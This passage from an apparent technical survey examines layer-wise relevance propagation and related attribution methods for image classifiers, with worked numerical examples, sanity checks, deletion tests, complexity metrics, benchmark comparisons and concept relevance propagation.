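In the small network, the output rises by 4 for each unit of x1 and by 1.5 for each unit of x2. Multiplying these gradients by the inputs gives 4 × 1 = 4 and 1.5 × 2 = 3, the same values the basic rule gives.

Shrikumar, Greenside and colleagues (2016), in *Not Just a Black Box*, proved that this is no coincidence. Consider the relevance that reaches x1 through h1. Its first factor is h1's share of the output, 2·h1 / output, and its second is x1's share of h1, x1 / h1. Multiplying both by the output's relevance gives

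(x1 / h1) × (2·h1 / output) × output = 2·x1

Both h1 and the output cancel, leaving x1 times the weights along the path. Summing over all paths gives x1 times the gradient. The same cancellation works for any number of layers. It also works with ReLUs, because an active ReLU has a slope of 1 and an inactive one passes on nothing under either method.

The proof requires that the network's nonlinear steps be ReLUs or similar (max-pooling is fine), that the denominators include the biases, that ε be zero, and that the starting point be the class score before softmax. Ancona, Öztireli and colleagues (2017) analysed other activation functions in *Towards better understanding of gradient-based attribution methods for Deep Neural Networks*. For an activation function f, LRP with a tiny ε replaces the slope at z with the ratio f(z)/z. The two are equal for an active ReLU but differ greatly for a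 sigmoid when z is near zero, where its output is about 0.5: at z = 0.01, the slope is 0.25 and the ratio is about 50. A few neurons with z close to zero can then dominate the map. Ancona and colleagues found that the method failed to give meaningful maps on networks with sigmoids.

Where the conditions do hold, the basic rule has the same weaknesses as the gradient. In the toy classifier 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the rule gives x no relevance at x = 2, where the ReLU is inactive. Shrikumar and colleagues object that an inactive ReLU can still carry information. Their method, DeepLIFT, compares each neuron's activation with its activation for a reference input. With x = 0 as the reference, DeepLIFT would attribute the whole score to x.

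Researchers disagree about whether a non-zero ε helps. *A Close Look at Decomposition-based XAI-Methods for Transformer Language Models* (2025) recommends computing the rule as gradient times input, which needs no ε because it involves no division. It calls the value of ε rather arbitrary and warns that ε may add noise or dampen the explanation. *Faster ISNet for Background Bias Mitigation on Deep Neural Networks* (2024) calls gradient times input noisy for deep networks and reports better results from optimizing maps made with the epsilon rule. The two papers have different aims and study different networks, so both may be right. Besides preventing division by zero, an ε large enough to matter makes the map differ from gradient times input.

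### The deep Taylor justification

Deep Taylor decomposition, which Montavon and colleagues developed after LRP, derives several of the rules above from one principle. A Taylor expansion approximates a function near a reference point by a sum with one term per input. Each term is the slope for that input multiplied by the input's distance from the reference point. This works badly for a whole network because a good reference point is hard to find and the gradients of a deep network are noisy, so deep Taylor decomposition expands each neuron separately.

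The neuron h2 = 2·x1 − 0.5·x2, with x1 = 1 and x2 = 2, shows how the choice of reference point determines the rule. The reference point should be an input for which h2 is zero, so that the terms explain all of its value. Shrinking both inputs to (0, 0) gives the terms 2 × 1 = 2 and −0.5 × 2 = −1, which is the basic rule. Another option is to reduce only the inputs with positive weights until h2 reaches zero, which lowers x1 to 0.5 and leaves x2 at 2. The terms are then 2 × (1 − 0.5) = 1 and −0.5 × (2 − 2) = 0, which is the z-plus rule. A path between these two gives the gamma rule, and stopping just short of (0, 0) gives the epsilon rule.

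The derivation can be repeated layer after layer only if a neuron's relevance equals its activation times a constant. This is true at the top of the network, but further down the "constant" depends on the activations. Samek and colleagues argue in their 2016 paper that this dependence is very weak because two nested sums dilute it. In the small network under z-plus, x1 has a relevance of 3 and an activation of 1, so its constant is 3. If x1 doubled, its relevance would be 7 and its constant 3.5. This change is modest, but the small network has only one hidden layer, and the argument gives no limit on how the error grows in a deep network.

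The reference points are also hard to interpret as images. Under z-plus, the reference point is (0.5, 2) for h2 but (0, 0) for h1, whose weights are both positive. Each neuron has a different imaginary reference image, so the finished map can't be read as a comparison with any single image.

The framework also leaves the choice of rule open, though the later chapter by Samek and colleagues uses it to justify some choices. For example, the epsilon rule's reference point is closer to the actual input than the basic rule's, and they think this explains why the epsilon rule is more stable. The framework does not cover the common alpha-beta setting of α = 2 and β = 1. Ancona and colleagues criticise the original form of the method for assuming that the input contains no evidence against the class, which was false in the tasks they tested.

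### Two networks that compute the same function

The output of the small network can be written in one step:

2·(x1 + x2) + (2·x1 − 0.5·x2) = 4·x1 + 1.5·x2

A network with no hidden layer and the weights 4 and 1.5 therefore computes the same function as the network with hidden neurons. Both of its contributions are positive, so z-plus assigns 4 to x1 and 3 to x2. With the hidden neurons, z-plus assigned 3 to x1 and 4 to x2, so the two maps rank the inputs in opposite orders.

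An attribution method is implementation invariant if it always gives the same map for the same function. Gradients are implementation invariant because they depend only on the function, and so is the basic rule wherever it equals gradient times input. The other rules are not, because they work neuron by neuron and different neurons can compute the same function. Pahde and colleagues cite an example by Montavon in which two implementations of one function got very different relevances.

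In practice the most common cause is batch normalization (BatchNorm), which many networks apply to each channel to stabilize training. After training, it subtracts a stored mean μ, divides by a stored standard deviation σ, multiplies by a learned scale s and adds a learned shift t. These numbers no longer depend on the image, so BatchNorm and the convolution before it are two linear steps in a row, like the two layers of the small network.

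Treating the filter and BatchNorm as separate layers can credit the wrong pixel. Suppose a filter computes x1 − x2 for pixel values x1 = 1 and x2 = 2 and gets −1, which BatchNorm multiplies by −1 to get 1. A rule that counts only positive contributions gives all the relevance to x1, because x1 is the only positive term in the filter's sum. But the value after BatchNorm is x2 − x1, so x1 lowered it and x2 raised it.

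Canonization avoids this by merging the two steps before LRP begins. If the convolution has weights w and bias b, the merged layer has

w_new = (s/σ)·w

b_new = (s/σ)·(b − μ) + t

The network's outputs stay the same. In the example, the merged filter computes x2 − x1, and all the relevance goes to x2.

Merging BatchNorm into a convolution is easy for VGG, ResNet and EfficientNet, which apply BatchNorm directly after the convolution. If BatchNorm comes first, the two can still be merged, but padding complicates this. BatchNorm does not shift the border of zeros that many convolutions add around their input, so the merged bias would have to be different near the edges.

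DenseNets are harder still because they put a ReLU between BatchNorm and the next convolution. Pahde and colleagues solve this by swapping BatchNorm and the ReLU, with the ReLU's threshold adjusted to keep the output the same. For example, if BatchNorm subtracts 2 and the ReLU then sets negative results to zero, raising every value below 2 to 2 and then subtracting 2 gives the same result. BatchNorm is then next to the convolution and can be merged with it. Canonization improved most of their quality scores, though not for every network and rule.

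Canonization restores implementation invariance for the pairs of layers that it merges, but not for networks in general, although Pahde and colleagues write that it overcomes the lack of invariance. For example, we could add ReLUs to h1 and h2 in the small network and subtract a third neuron, ReLU(0.5·x2 − 2·x1), from the output. For non-negative inputs, the result is still 4·x1 + 1.5·x2. At the inputs 1 and 2, the third neuron is inactive, so z-plus again gives 3 and 4, and the ReLUs prevent canonization from merging any layers.

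### Relative LRP

Nyiri and Gibaru (2025), in *Relative Layer-Wise Relevance Propagation*, blame most of LRP's problems on small denominators. When they applied the epsilon rule to ResNet-50, the numbers grew too large for the computer to represent unless ε was above 1, and with ε that large the maps were poor. Their method, R-LRP, leaves out the denominator and has no parameters to set. Each neuron gets its activation times the weight times the relevance of the neuron above, divided only by the number of inputs to the neuron above.

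They state that R-LRP conserves the total "up to a factor". In the small network, the formula gives h1 a score of 21 and h2 a score of 3.5, then x1 a score of 14 and x2 a score of 19.25. The input scores sum to 33.25, or 4.75 times the output. If both inputs double, the factor rises to 19. Any set of scores with a nonzero sum adds up to the output times some factor, so very little remains of the original constraint.

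Leaving out the denominator also changes what the scores mean. In the basic rule, the denominator cancels the activation of each hidden neuron along a path. Without it, those activations remain, so a path through h1, whose activation is 3, counts three times as much as it should compared with a path through h2. R-LRP therefore gives extra weight to paths through strongly active neurons. The maps may be tidy, but their values are no longer shares of the score.

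Nyiri and Gibaru tested the maps by keeping only the highest-scoring input values in each image and setting the rest to zero. With 15% of the values kept, a cat-or-dog classifier built on VGG-16 was correct 81% of the time using R-LRP's scores and at most 62% using those of the other rules. Guessing would give 50%. They compared R-LRP with single rules at fixed settings, not with the combinations of different rules for different layers that LRP's developers recommend. One of the settings was α = β = 0.5 in Bach and colleagues' notation, which gives positive relevance to inputs that lowered a neuron's activation. The test shows that R-LRP can find pixels that are sufficient for the classifier, but not that it beats LRP as practitioners normally use it.

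R-LRP also needs an exception for the skip connections of a ResNet, which carry a layer's input past a few convolutions and add it to their output. The two branches produce scores of different sizes, and adding them directly left visible artefacts in the maps. Nyiri and Gibaru therefore divide each branch's scores by their sum, which can again be small.

### LRP for transformers

Transformers contain operations that the rules above do not cover. In an attention layer, each token becomes a weighted sum of values from other tokens. The weights also depend on the image, so the network multiplies two quantities that both come from the input. If an attention weight of 0.8 multiplies a value of 5 to give 4, gradient times input assigns 4 to the weight and 4 to the value. This breaks conservation, because the total is 8 instead of 4.

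One solution is to treat the weight as a constant and give the whole 4 to the value. Pahde and colleagues use such a rule for parts of EfficientNet in which one signal scales another. It conserves the total, but the map leaves out why the network attended to that token. The other solution is to give 2 to the weight and 2 to the value. Shrikumar and colleagues' rule for products in DeepLIFT does this when both reference values are zero.

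AttnLRP, which Achtibat and colleagues introduced in 2024, also splits the product equally, so relevance flows back into the computation of the attention weights. The softmax at the end of that computation, like the sigmoid, has a nonzero output when its inputs are zero, so AttnLRP derives a separate rule for it from a Taylor expansion. Transformers also use layer normalization instead of BatchNorm. Layer normalization calculates a new mean and standard deviation for every input, so it cannot be merged with a neighbouring layer, and AttnLRP passes relevance through it unchanged.

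Later work has tried to make such rules easier to apply. Ancona and colleagues had already shown that a few lines of code can replace the gradient of an activation function with LRP's ratio, while ordinary gradient code computes the rest. *Always Keep Your Promises* (2025) extends this idea in a method called DynamicLRP. Deep-learning software records every operation of a forward pass in a graph, then follows the graph backwards to compute gradients. DynamicLRP sends relevance through the same graph, so it needs a rule for each type of operation rather than a new implementation for each architecture. However, two programs that compute the same function with different operations can still produce different maps, unless the rules reduce to gradient times input.

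## Checking a single map for faithfulness and complexity

Grad-CAM, its variants and the LRP rules can produce a dozen different maps of the same decision, with no ground truth to show which is right. Researchers therefore test maps indirectly. The quickest test scrambles the network's weights and checks whether the map changes. A more demanding test removes the parts of the image that the map marks and measures how the class score changes. If a map passes both, researchers can try the method on artificial images or networks whose correct explanation is already known. These tests all measure faithfulness, and separate metrics cover whether a person can read the map.

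### Randomizing the weights

An edge detector uses no information about a classifier or its training, yet its output can look much like an attribution map. Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, warned against judging maps by eye for this reason. In their first test, they replaced the learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and recomputed the map after each step. Randomising the weights destroys what the network learned, so a map that stays the same can't depend on it.

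Randomizing the network's layers changed the maps from plain gradients and Grad-CAM. It barely changed the maps from guided backpropagation, which discards negative gradients at every ReLU, or from Guided Grad-CAM, which takes its fine detail from guided backpropagation. Sixt, Granz and Landgraf (2019), in *When Explanations Lie*, later traced part of this result to a bug that kept the maps identical even after the randomization had reached the early layers. In their own version, randomizing the last layer still did not change the guided backpropagation maps.

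In the second test, Adebayo and colleagues shuffled the labels of the training images and trained the same kind of network until it predicted more than 95% of the shuffled labels, which it could do only by memorizing them. On new images it did no better than guessing. Its guided backpropagation map for a handwritten zero still put positive relevance on most of the digit, so someone who saw only the map could have taken it for a sensible explanation.

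Whether a map has "changed" depends on how one compares the two versions. With gradient times input, the outline of a bird remained visible after several blocks of layers had random weights. The ranking of the pixels also stayed similar when the researchers ignored the signs of the scores, but the correlation fell to about zero almost at once when they kept the signs. The outline comes from the input, not the gradient, because black pixels always score 0. The test result also depends on the task. Yona and Greenfeld (2021), in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, argue that some methods fail because of the images and labels in the test, not because they ignore the weights.

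Noise, on the other hand, passes easily. A common way to compare maps is the structural similarity index (SSIM), which works patch by patch. One of its factors is

(2σ_AB + C) / (σ_A² + σ_B² + C)

where σ_AB is the covariance of the two patches, σ_A² and σ_B² are their variances, and C is a small constant. Two patches of unrelated noise have an expected covariance of zero, so the factor is close to zero and the maps count as very different. A method that ignored the network and returned fresh noise each time would get a nearly perfect score. Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, point out that gradients in deep ReLU networks behave much like noise, which helps them in this test. They recommend using it only to establish whether randomization has any effect on a map, and never to rank the methods that pass.

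*AgroVisNet* (2026), which presents a plant disease classifier, uses the test in this modest way. Randomizing the output layer and the last stage made the Grad-CAM maps almost uniform, and they no longer followed the leaf.

### Removing the marked regions

Passing the first test shows only that a map depends on the network somehow. A deletion test asks whether the marked pixels matter. It replaces them in order of their scores, highest first, and records the class score after each step. Pixel flipping does this one pixel at a time and region perturbation one region at a time. The usual summary is the area over the perturbation curve (AoPC), the average drop in the class score f over L steps:

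AoPC = (1/(L + 1)) Σ_k (f(x_0) − f(x_k)), with k from 0 to L

Here x_0 is the original image and x_k is the image after k replacements. Suppose replacing regions in one map's order lowers the score from 10 to 6, 4 and 3, while another map's order lowers it from 10 to 9, 7 and 3. Both end at 3, but the first map has an AoPC of (0 + 4 + 6 + 7)/4 = 4.25 and the second only 2.75, because the first ranks the important regions higher. An insertion test instead adds the highest-scoring pixels to an empty image and measures how fast the score recovers.

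These numbers mean little without a control. In *AgroVisNet*, Grad-CAM and Grad-CAM++ had insertion scores of 0.932 and 0.925, only slightly above the 0.902 from adding pixels in random order.

The result of a deletion test can depend on what replaces the removed pixels. For example, a classifier might compute the score 2·x1 + x2 for an image with x1 = 1 and x2 = 3. If the test sets pixels to 0, removing x1 lowers the score by 2 and removing x2 lowers it by 3, so the best map ranks x2 first. If the test instead uses the dataset average, say 0 for x1 and 2 for x2, the drops are 2 and 1, and the best map ranks x1 first. *Back to the Baseline* (2025) ran the deletion test for more than 15 attribution methods on ResNet-50 with over 2,000 photographs, replacing the removed pixels with noise, a single value, shuffled or averaged local pixels, or altered frequencies. The ranking of the methods depended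 heavily on the replacement.

A photograph with grey holes is also unlike anything the network saw in training, so the score may fall because the image looks strange rather than because the network has lost its evidence. ROAR deals with this by retraining the network on the altered images, but it then tests a different network from the one the map explained. The retrained network may also learn to recognise a class from the shape of the holes. Sixt and colleagues note that guided backpropagation and integrated gradients, which averages the gradient along a path from a blank image to the photograph, both did worse than a random ranking under ROAR. ROAR therefore does not separate guided backpropagation, which failed the randomization test, from integrated gradients, which they consider sound.

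*Benchmarking the Attribution Quality of Vision Models* (2024) proposes removing one part of an image at a time while keeping the altered images within the range the network can handle. In this test of 23 methods, integrated gradients could beat both CAM-based and occlusion-style methods, and the sign of the scores mattered more than researchers had assumed.

Another common metric, faithfulness correlation, replaces random sets of pixels and checks whether the drop in the class score matches the sum of their attributions. *HiLRP* (2026) computed it for 118 combinations of recent networks and attribution methods. The scores varied too much from image to image (standard deviation about 0.23) to distinguish the methods.

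### Comparing with a known answer

A network may classify a photograph of a bird by the branch it sits on, so a person's outline of the bird is not necessarily the correct explanation. *Unifying VXAI* (2025), a review of evaluation metrics, therefore treats agreement with human markings as a test of plausibility rather than faithfulness. To test faithfulness, researchers need images in which only one explanation is possible.

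*How to Evaluate and Refine your CAM* (2026) comes close to that by pasting circles, squares and triangles onto crowded scenes from the *Where's Waldo?* books. The shapes vary in colour, size, angle and position, and no shape goes with a particular background, so a network has to use the shape itself to classify it correctly. Some shapes are very small, to show how coarse the maps from methods like Grad-CAM are.

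*XAI-Units* (2025) argues that a designed answer key may be wrong about a trained network, because the network may solve the task imperfectly or in another way. It favors networks whose weights the researcher sets by hand.

Even when the network solves the task perfectly, a method can lose points against the answer key for describing the network correctly. Suppose a pixel a inside a shape equals signal plus noise, and a nearby background pixel b contains only the same noise. With a signal of 1 and noise of 3, a is 4 and b is 3. The network can recover the signal by computing a − b, and the basic LRP rule then gives a score of 4 to a and −3 to b. By the answer key, the score for b is a mistake because b reveals nothing about the shape, but the network does use b. *Minimizing False-Positive Attributions in Explanations of Non-Linear Models* (2025) studies such "suppressor pixels" on XAI-TRIS,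 a set of 40,000 artificial images, and counts attributions to them as false positives.

*FunnyBirds* (2023) derives its answer key from the network being explained. The dataset contains 50,500 computer-generated pictures of 50 invented bird species, each defined by a combination of five body parts. A human expert identified 97.4% of the test birds correctly, so the task is solvable. The software can draw the same bird without its beak, and the change in the network's output shows how much the beak mattered. *A Synthetic Ground-Truth Framework for the Evaluation of Explainable AI Methods* (2026) says that this approach produces an answer key that closely matches the model's actual decision process. However, the approach assumes that a part "counted towards" the output only to the extent that removing it changes the output. In the toy classifier 1 − max(0, 1 − x), the gradient would fail such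 a test for giving x a score of zero. The approach also tests only whole parts, so it can't be used to judge the fine detail inside a wing.

### The dispute over modified backpropagation

Methods that send something other than the gradient back through the network, including guided backpropagation and most LRP rules, do badly in the randomization test but well in deletion tests. Researchers disagree about which result to believe.

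Sixt and colleagues gave a mathematical reason for the failures. The z-plus rule passes relevance down in positive shares, and mixing these shares repeatedly reduces the differences between classes. Suppose class A has 90% of its relevance on neuron 1 and 10% on neuron 2, while class B has the reverse. In each layer below, a neuron passes 60% of its relevance to the neuron directly beneath it and 40% to the other one. After one layer the split for class A is 58 to 42, after two it is 51.6 to 48.4, and after three it is 50.3 to 49.7. Class B's splits are the reverse, so the two maps are now almost the same. In general, the maps converge to one pattern, not necessarily an even one, that the upper layers can only scale up or down, because the product of the layers' non-negative matrices approaches rank 1.

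Negative shares can prevent this. If each neuron passed 150% to one neighbour and −50% to the other, the difference between the classes would double at every layer.

Sixt and colleagues measured convergence by passing pairs of random relevance values down from near the top of a network and comparing the results. They tested VGG-16, ResNet-50 and a small network. Nearly all the modified methods converged to a cosine similarity of at least 0.99, where 1 means that two maps differ only in scale. These included the alpha-beta rule at its common setting of α = 2 and β = 1, despite its negative shares. With α = 5 and β = 4, the rule converged less on VGG-16, but the maps were noisy. DeepLIFT and the basic LRP rule, which equals gradient times input, did not converge. For a picture of a cat and a dog, the z-plus maps for "Persian cat" and "King Charles spaniel" were practically identical.

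They also tested the mixture that uses the basic rule in the fully connected layers and the alpha-beta rule in the convolutional layers. On VGG-16, randomizing the weights changed the maps, but only through coarse changes in brightness from region to region. On ResNet-50, which has just one fully connected layer, the convergence remained.

Binder and colleagues, who include several of LRP's developers, replied that a faithful map should partly survive the randomization. For 1,000 photographs, they blurred the 30 patches that scored highest in each map. The networks' scores fell much faster when the patches came from guided backpropagation or several LRP variants than when they came from gradients, gradient times input or integrated gradients. A method that ignored the network should not be able to pick patches this well.

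Their explanation starts with the layers that keep their learned weights. If those layers do not respond to the surface of a lake, no random layer above them can make the lake matter, so a faithful map leaves it blank before and after randomization. Strong activations also tend to remain important. If the activations in one group are ten times as large as those in another group with the same number of activations, the theorem in Binder and colleagues implies that random weights will make the weaker group contribute more at most about 3% of the time. In ResNets, skip connections also carry information past the randomized layer. When the researchers randomized one convolution near the end of ResNet-34, the class scores stayed strongly correlated with the old ones. The LRP map barely changed, which was correct because the network had barely changed.

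These arguments explain why maps look alike before and after randomization, but they don't address the cat-and-spaniel example, in which the weights stay the same and only the class changes. Pahde and colleagues, three of whom also worked on the reply, later measured how similar a map is to one for another class chosen at random. For Excitation Backprop, which is equivalent to using z-plus throughout, the similarity was 1.00 on VGG-16 and 0.97 on ResNet-18. For a mixture of the epsilon and z-plus rules, it was 0.57 and 0.70. The objection holds for z-plus alone, but mixing rules reduces the problem considerably on these two networks.

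The same study mostly used z-plus to explain a network that answers questions about pictures of simple objects. After canonization, which merges BatchNorm into neighbouring layers, 83% to 86% of the relevance lay on the objects that the question required. But the maps for different answers had a similarity of at least 0.99, so they correctly showed which parts of the picture the network used but almost nothing about why it gave one answer rather than another.

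*Unifying Perplexing Behaviors in Modified BP Attributions through Alignment Perspective* (Zheng, Sang and Xu, 2025) offers an explanation that fits both sets of results. A ReLU neuron is active only if its weights point roughly in the direction of the image. Adding up the weights of the active neurons, while filtering out negative terms in the backward pass, produces something that resembles the image. The paper proves that the result approximates the image for a wide network with one hidden layer and random weights. The maps therefore still resemble the image after the weights are randomized. In a trained network, the maps show the input information that active neurons respond to, and deleting that information lowers the score. On this view, the maps are useful for seeing which information in the image the network responds to, but their values do not measure how much each pixel contributed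 to the score.

Modified backpropagation may not be the only cause of unfaithful maps. *Feature salience* (2026) tested two versions of LRP, integrated gradients and two other methods on images with watermarks and altered lightness, alongside edge filters that use no model. It concludes that the maps reflect what stands out in the image more than what is informative for the task.

### Sparseness, entropy and compactness

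A faithful map may still be unreadable. The usual metrics of map complexity look at how the scores are distributed and start by dividing each score, without its sign, by the total. Sparseness is often the Gini index, which economists use for inequality of income. If v_1 to v_n are the scores in ascending order and S is their sum, then

Gini = 1 − 2 Σ_k (v_k / S) · (n − k + 0.5) / n

Entropy = −Σ_k (v_k / S) · ln(v_k / S)

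A four-pixel map with the scores (1, 1, 1, 1) has a Gini index of 0 and an entropy of ln 4, or about 1.39. Both values mean that the relevance is spread as evenly as possible. The map (0, 0, 0, 4) has a Gini index of 0.75, the highest possible with four pixels, and an entropy of 0. A catalogue of metrics by the German research centre DFKI lists cruder alternatives, such as counting the scores above a threshold or measuring the map's file size in bytes, since sparse maps compress well.

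Neither the Gini index nor entropy depends on where the scores are in the map. In a 10-by-10 map with four equal nonzero scores and zeros elsewhere, the Gini index is 0.96 and the entropy is ln 4, whether the four pixels form a block in the middle or are in the four corners.

Mesgari, Ma and colleagues (2026), in *Structural Compactness as a Complementary Criterion for Explanation Quality*, propose a measure that does depend on position. It keeps the highest-scoring 20% of the pixels, ignoring signs, and connects them by a minimum spanning tree, the shortest set of lines that joins all the points. It also draws the tightest outline without dents around them, the convex hull. With N pixels, a tree of length T and a hull of area A, the score is, up to a constant factor,

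compactness = (N / T) · (1 / √A)

The block of four pixels has a tree of length 3 and a hull of area 1, so its compactness is 4/3 × 1 = 1.33. The four corners have a tree of length 27 and a hull of area 81, so their compactness is 4/27 × 1/9 = 0.016. The first map is 81 times as compact, although both maps have the same sparseness and entropy.

On photographs, compactness correlates with sparseness (up to 0.85), but it also distinguishes some maps that older metrics score almost equally. Mesgari and colleagues show two LRP maps with compactness scores of 160.6 and 124.9. Their scores on effective complexity, which counts the pixels that matter, were 50,172 and 50,176. The images have only 224 × 224 = 50,176 pixels, so effective complexity was almost at its maximum and could hardly have distinguished any two maps.

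Grad-CAM got the best scores, 265 on ResNet-34 and 198 on VGG-16. A mixture of LRP's epsilon, z-plus and flat rules came next with 145 and 140, and integrated gradients scored 116 and 118. Much of Grad-CAM's lead comes from enlarging a small grid, which guarantees connected blobs, and Mesgari and colleagues admit that their measure favours blobs. When they applied the flat rule, which spreads relevance evenly, to more and more of the lower layers, the score peaked at ten layers, though they thought the maps looked best at about one. As they expected, the measure had no consistent correlation with faithfulness or localization. They have not yet checked it against people's judgements.

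### Sparser maps and more faithful maps

Pahde and colleagues tested canonization on four networks with photographs from 50 ImageNet classes, and compared Excitation Backprop with two mixtures of LRP rules. They measured complexity by sparseness, faithfulness by AoPC with blurred regions, and localization by how much relevance fell inside the box around the object. They also measured robustness to small changes in the image and the similarity between maps for different classes. The table gives four of these scores before and after canonization. Higher is better except in the last column.

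| Network and method | Sparseness | Faithfulness | Relevance inside the box | Similarity across classes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| VGG-16, Excitation Backprop | 0.57 → 0.59 | 0.35 → 0.36 | 0.68 → 0.70 | 1.00 → 1.00 |
| VGG-16, LRP alpha2-beta1 | 0.70 → 0.84 | 0.38 → 0.39 | 0.65 → 0.77 | 0.59 → 0.66 |
| VGG-16, LRP epsilon-plus | 0.51 → 0.62 | 0.36 → 0.39 | 0.64 → 0.71 | 0.57 → 0.54 |
| ResNet-18, Excitation Backprop | 0.55 → 0.57 | 0.29 → 0.29 | 0.66 → 0.67 | 0.97 → 0.97 |
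| ResNet-18, LRP alpha2-beta1 | 0.67 → 0.76 | 0.32 → 0.32 | 0.69 → 0.75 | 0.65 → 0.61 |
| ResNet-18, LRP epsilon-plus | 0.51 → 0.58 | 0.30 → 0.30 | 0.65 → 0.69 | 0.70 → 0.70 |
| EfficientNet-B0, Excitation Backprop | 0.85 → 0.70 | 0.24 → 0.27 | 0.79 → 0.72 | 0.99 → 1.00 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP alpha2-beta1 | 0.75 → 0.77 | 0.29 → 0.20 | 0.79 → 0.73 | 0.57 → 0.51 |
| EfficientNet-B0, LRP epsilon-plus | 0.50 → 0.73 | 0.28 → 0.30 | 0.69 → 0.79 | 0.61 → 0.65 |
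| DenseNet-121, Excitation Backprop | 0.66 → 0.62 | 0.15 → 0.31 | 0.53 → 0.73 | 0.75 → 0.89 |
| DenseNet-121, LRP alpha2-beta1 | 0.82 → 0.81 | 0.25 → 0.33 | 0.68 → 0.81 | 0.40 → 0.44 |
| DenseNet-121, LRP epsilon-plus | 0.67 → 0.66 | 0.26 → 0.33 | 0.71 → 0.77 | 0.39 → 0.48 |

Sparseness and faithfulness improved together in only four of the twelve rows. On VGG-16, the alpha2-beta1 maps became much sparser, from 0.70 to 0.84, while their faithfulness hardly changed. On DenseNet-121, the Excitation Backprop maps became slightly less sparse and twice as faithful. Pahde and colleagues explain that the original DenseNet maps concentrated on small groups of pixels that did not represent what the network did. This concentration had raised their sparseness scores. Pahde and colleagues describe DenseNet as the only exception to a general gain in sparseness, but the Excitation Backprop maps on EfficientNet-B0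 also became less sparse and more faithful.

Class similarity often rose after canonization, which is normally a bad sign. Pahde and colleagues suggest that this happened because relevance had moved onto the main object, so maps for different classes overlapped more. Photographers also tend to put the object in the middle, so any map concentrated in the middle of the image can easily get a good localization score.

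They tested 1,296 combinations of γ on VGG-13, each with and without canonization (2,592 settings in all). High values of γ in the lowest convolutions removed noise, which improved faithfulness, localization and sparseness. The lowest layers also accounted for nearly all the differences in robustness. Similarity across classes depended mostly on γ in the fully connected layers. This fits the convergence argument, because information about the class enters at the top of the network, and a rule that blurs it there cannot recover it further down.

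### Benchmarks and the standing of Grad-CAM and LRP

In *Navigating the Maze of Explainable AI*, Klein, Lüth and colleagues (2024) built a much larger benchmark, LATEC, to find out how much rankings depend on the choice of metric. It applies 17 attribution methods to images, 3D scans and point clouds, with three datasets and three networks for each type of data. It scores the maps with 20 metrics: 11 for faithfulness, six for robustness and three for complexity, which makes 7,560 combinations. Because the raw scores have no common scale, Klein and colleagues rank the methods under each metric and report the average rank and how much the metrics disagree.

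The metrics often disagreed. For occlusion, gradient times input, DeepLIFT and ScoreCAM (a CAM variant), they agreed significantly more than random rankings would in only about 27% of cases. Researchers who use only one or two metrics can therefore find a clear winner by luck, or by choosing a metric that favors their own method.

On images, LRP ranked first on all three complexity metrics, but between 11th and 16th on ten of the 11 faithfulness metrics. Expected gradients, a version of integrated gradients that averages over several reference images, was among the best for faithfulness and robustness but last on every complexity metric. Klein and colleagues describe LRP's result as a trade-off, in which giving relevance to very few pixels makes the map look simple but leaves out pixels that matter.

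LATEC itself casts doubt on the complexity half of this result. All three complexity metrics treat pixels as independent, so they favor scattered single pixels over a compact blob. Grad-CAM came 12th of 17 for complexity on average, although its maps look tidier than most and would rank near the top by the spanning-tree measure. In the faithfulness half, LRP's low rank partly reflects the setup. LATEC averages over convolutional networks and a transformer, and on the transformer LRP worked only with a rule resembling z-plus and did not conserve relevance.

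LRP does better in newer comparisons. *Pixel-level Certified Explanations via Randomized Smoothing* (2025) tested maps with a guarantee that small changes to the image won't alter them. On ResNet-18, the network's confidence fell most when the deleted pixels were those marked by LRP or by RISE, which hides random parts of the image, and least when they were those marked by Grad-CAM. *DeepFaith* (2025) ranked methods on ten faithfulness scores. In two of its ImageNet comparisons, LRP had average ranks of 4.5 and 5.0, ahead of Grad-CAM with 8.2 and 6.6. LATEC had found average faithfulness for Grad-CAM on images, so which of the two methods ranks higher depends on the study.

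A method's settings can matter as much as the choice of method. *Playing the network backward* (2026) tuned LRP once for localization and once for faithfulness. The table shows the pointing game score, which is how often the map's brightest point lay on the object, and the class score left after pixel flipping, where lower is better.

| Method | Pointing game | Score after pixel flipping |
|---|---|---|
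| Plain gradient | 0.556 | 5.91 |
| LRP epsilon, tuned for localization | 0.775 | 5.14 |
| LRP epsilon, tuned for faithfulness | 0.699 | 4.91 |
| LRP gamma mixture, tuned for localization | 0.842 | 4.53 |
| LRP gamma mixture, tuned for faithfulness | 0.834 | 4.43 |

Improving faithfulness reduced localization considerably with the epsilon rule but very little with the gamma mixture, which uses different rules at different depths. Both versions of the gamma mixture beat the epsilon rule on both measures. *Local Additive Feature Attribution* (2026) traces many reported failures of attribution methods to unstated choices of this kind, such as the fill-in value or the backpropagation rule.

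Grad-CAM does best on tests of whether a map locates the object. In *HiLRP*, it scored 0.98 and 1.00 in the pointing game on the two convolutional networks, and did nearly as well on several transformers that keep a grid of image positions. On EfficientViT, whose last layers do not keep such a grid, it did worse than a randomly placed point. The original form of LRP could not run on any of the modern networks in that comparison.

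## Splitting the map by concept with concept relevance propagation

An LRP map sums the relevance that reaches each pixel through all neurons. Achtibat, Dreyer and colleagues introduced concept relevance propagation (CRP) in *From Attribution Maps to Human-Understandable Explanations through Concept Relevance Propagation* to separate these contributions. CRP runs a backward pass for each channel of interest and blocks the other channels in the same layer.

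### The conditional backward pass

Making a conditional map takes five steps:

1. Run the image through the network and choose an output, usually the score of the predicted class. All other outputs get a relevance of zero.
2. Choose a layer and one or more of its channels.
3. Pass relevance back from the output to that layer by the usual LRP rules.
4. Set the relevance of every other channel in the layer to zero.
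5. Pass the remaining relevance back to the pixels. The pixel scores form the conditional map, and their sum is the chosen channels' contribution to the class score.

Ordinary LRP already includes the masking in step 1, because without it the map would mix the evidence for all the classes. CRP does the same thing inside the network. In the notation of the LRP rules, the basic rule becomes

R_i = Σ_j (z_ij / z_j) · m_j · R_j

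where m_j is 1 if neuron j belongs to a chosen channel and 0 if it doesn't. All positions of a channel have the same m_j because they come from the same filter. In layers where the user has chosen no channels, every m_j is 1 and the formula is the ordinary rule. The other LRP rules work the same way with their own fractions.

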